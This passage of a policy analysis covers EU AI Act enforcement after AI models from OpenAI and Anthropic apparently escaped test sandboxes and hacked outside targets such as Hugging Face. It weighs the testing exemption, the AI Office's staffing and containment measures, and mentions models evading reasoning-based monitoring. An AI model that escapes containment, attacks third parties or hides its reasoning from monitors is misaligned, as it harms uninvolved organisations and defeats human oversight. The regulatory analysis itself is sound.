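The first details came out in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes questions about security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and how providers monitor the use of their models. All three are tasks in the Code. According to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent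 formal requests.

In November, the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk adds that it asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. With that question, the Commission is collecting evidence on feasibility. One monitoring method listed in the Code, reading the model's hidden reasoning, will stop working if models no longer write their reasoning down.

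On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". By 6 December, it had not announced an investigation, and neither company had received a fine over the incidents.

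Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that critics think enforcement is too slow and has too few resources. In 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. Before the office's enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Shortly before August, Virkkunen explained in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the EU planned to expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, but did not expect the added capacity to be operational until 2027.

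The regulator's workload may grow faster than its staff. When the chairs wrote the chapter, they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria. A regulator with 40 specialists could read reports from 15 companies closely, but not from several times as many. If the reports go unread, companies will still bear the burden of producing them, with little benefit to public safety.

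### Whether the Act covers tests

The two cases may depend less on feasibility than on whether the Act covers incidents that happen during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Legal experts argued in October that this exclusion covers both incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

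The Act's plain wording supports the experts. The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition badly, even if it leads to a real hack, because neither company planned to test its agents on Hugging Face or the other victims.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and that including development would mean very little if everything before launch were exempt. The Code also asks signatories to manage risks and report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Its security measures include sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop a model from escaping. However, the Code is voluntary, so it cannot give the Commission powers that the Act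 does not.

Much may therefore depend on which models escaped. Tests run on a model after it went on sale were not pre-market tests. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a company could hardly treat such a version of a commercial model as a separate model. Testing a completely new model would be easier to defend as research.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. This suggests OpenAI thought the Act might apply, though a cautious company would report an incident even if it believed the law did not require it.

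There are good reasons for the law to cover testing before launch. A model can be most dangerous at that stage, when its developer is testing its full abilities with the safeguards off, and the organisations it attacks have not agreed to take part in the research. But the Code itself requires these tests, and companies may test less thoroughly if every accident leads to a fine. A workable rule would let companies look for dangerous capabilities but hold them responsible for containing the model during the tests.

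### What the cases could show

If the Act covers the incidents, the AI Office will have to decide whether the companies could reasonably have prevented them. Its decision could support either side of the argument over whether the duties are feasible.

It may find that a company left out an ordinary precaution, such as cutting the test environment off from the internet. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, so this precaution was feasible, at least after the event. A breach caused by such an omission would not be evidence that providers cannot manage the risk. The Code has listed loss of control as a risk since 2025 and tells providers to plan for a model that tries to escape, which would weaken any argument by the company that nobody had foreseen this kind of escape.

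The AI Office may find that a company used the best containment available and the model escaped anyway. That is plausible, since OpenAI's models later found ways out of hardened virtual machines when the company asked them to try. The Code requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable, not that companies prevent every escape, which nobody could do in that case. A company that cannot contain a model reliably can still run smaller tests, physically disconnect the machines or wait.

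The investigation could also reveal how long the companies took to notice the attacks. The five-day deadline for reporting a breach starts only when a provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so poor monitoring delays the duty to report. If both companies found the attacks quickly from their own logs, that would be good evidence that providers can meet the monitoring duties for models they run themselves. If the victims had to tell them, the AI Office would have to ask whether better monitoring was available.

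Either finding would apply most directly to two of the richest AI companies in the world. Precautions that OpenAI can afford may be too expensive for Marlow, which has 400 employees. But Marlow's model is also less likely to break out of a well-built sandbox, and the Code allows Marlow to match its precautions to that smaller risk.
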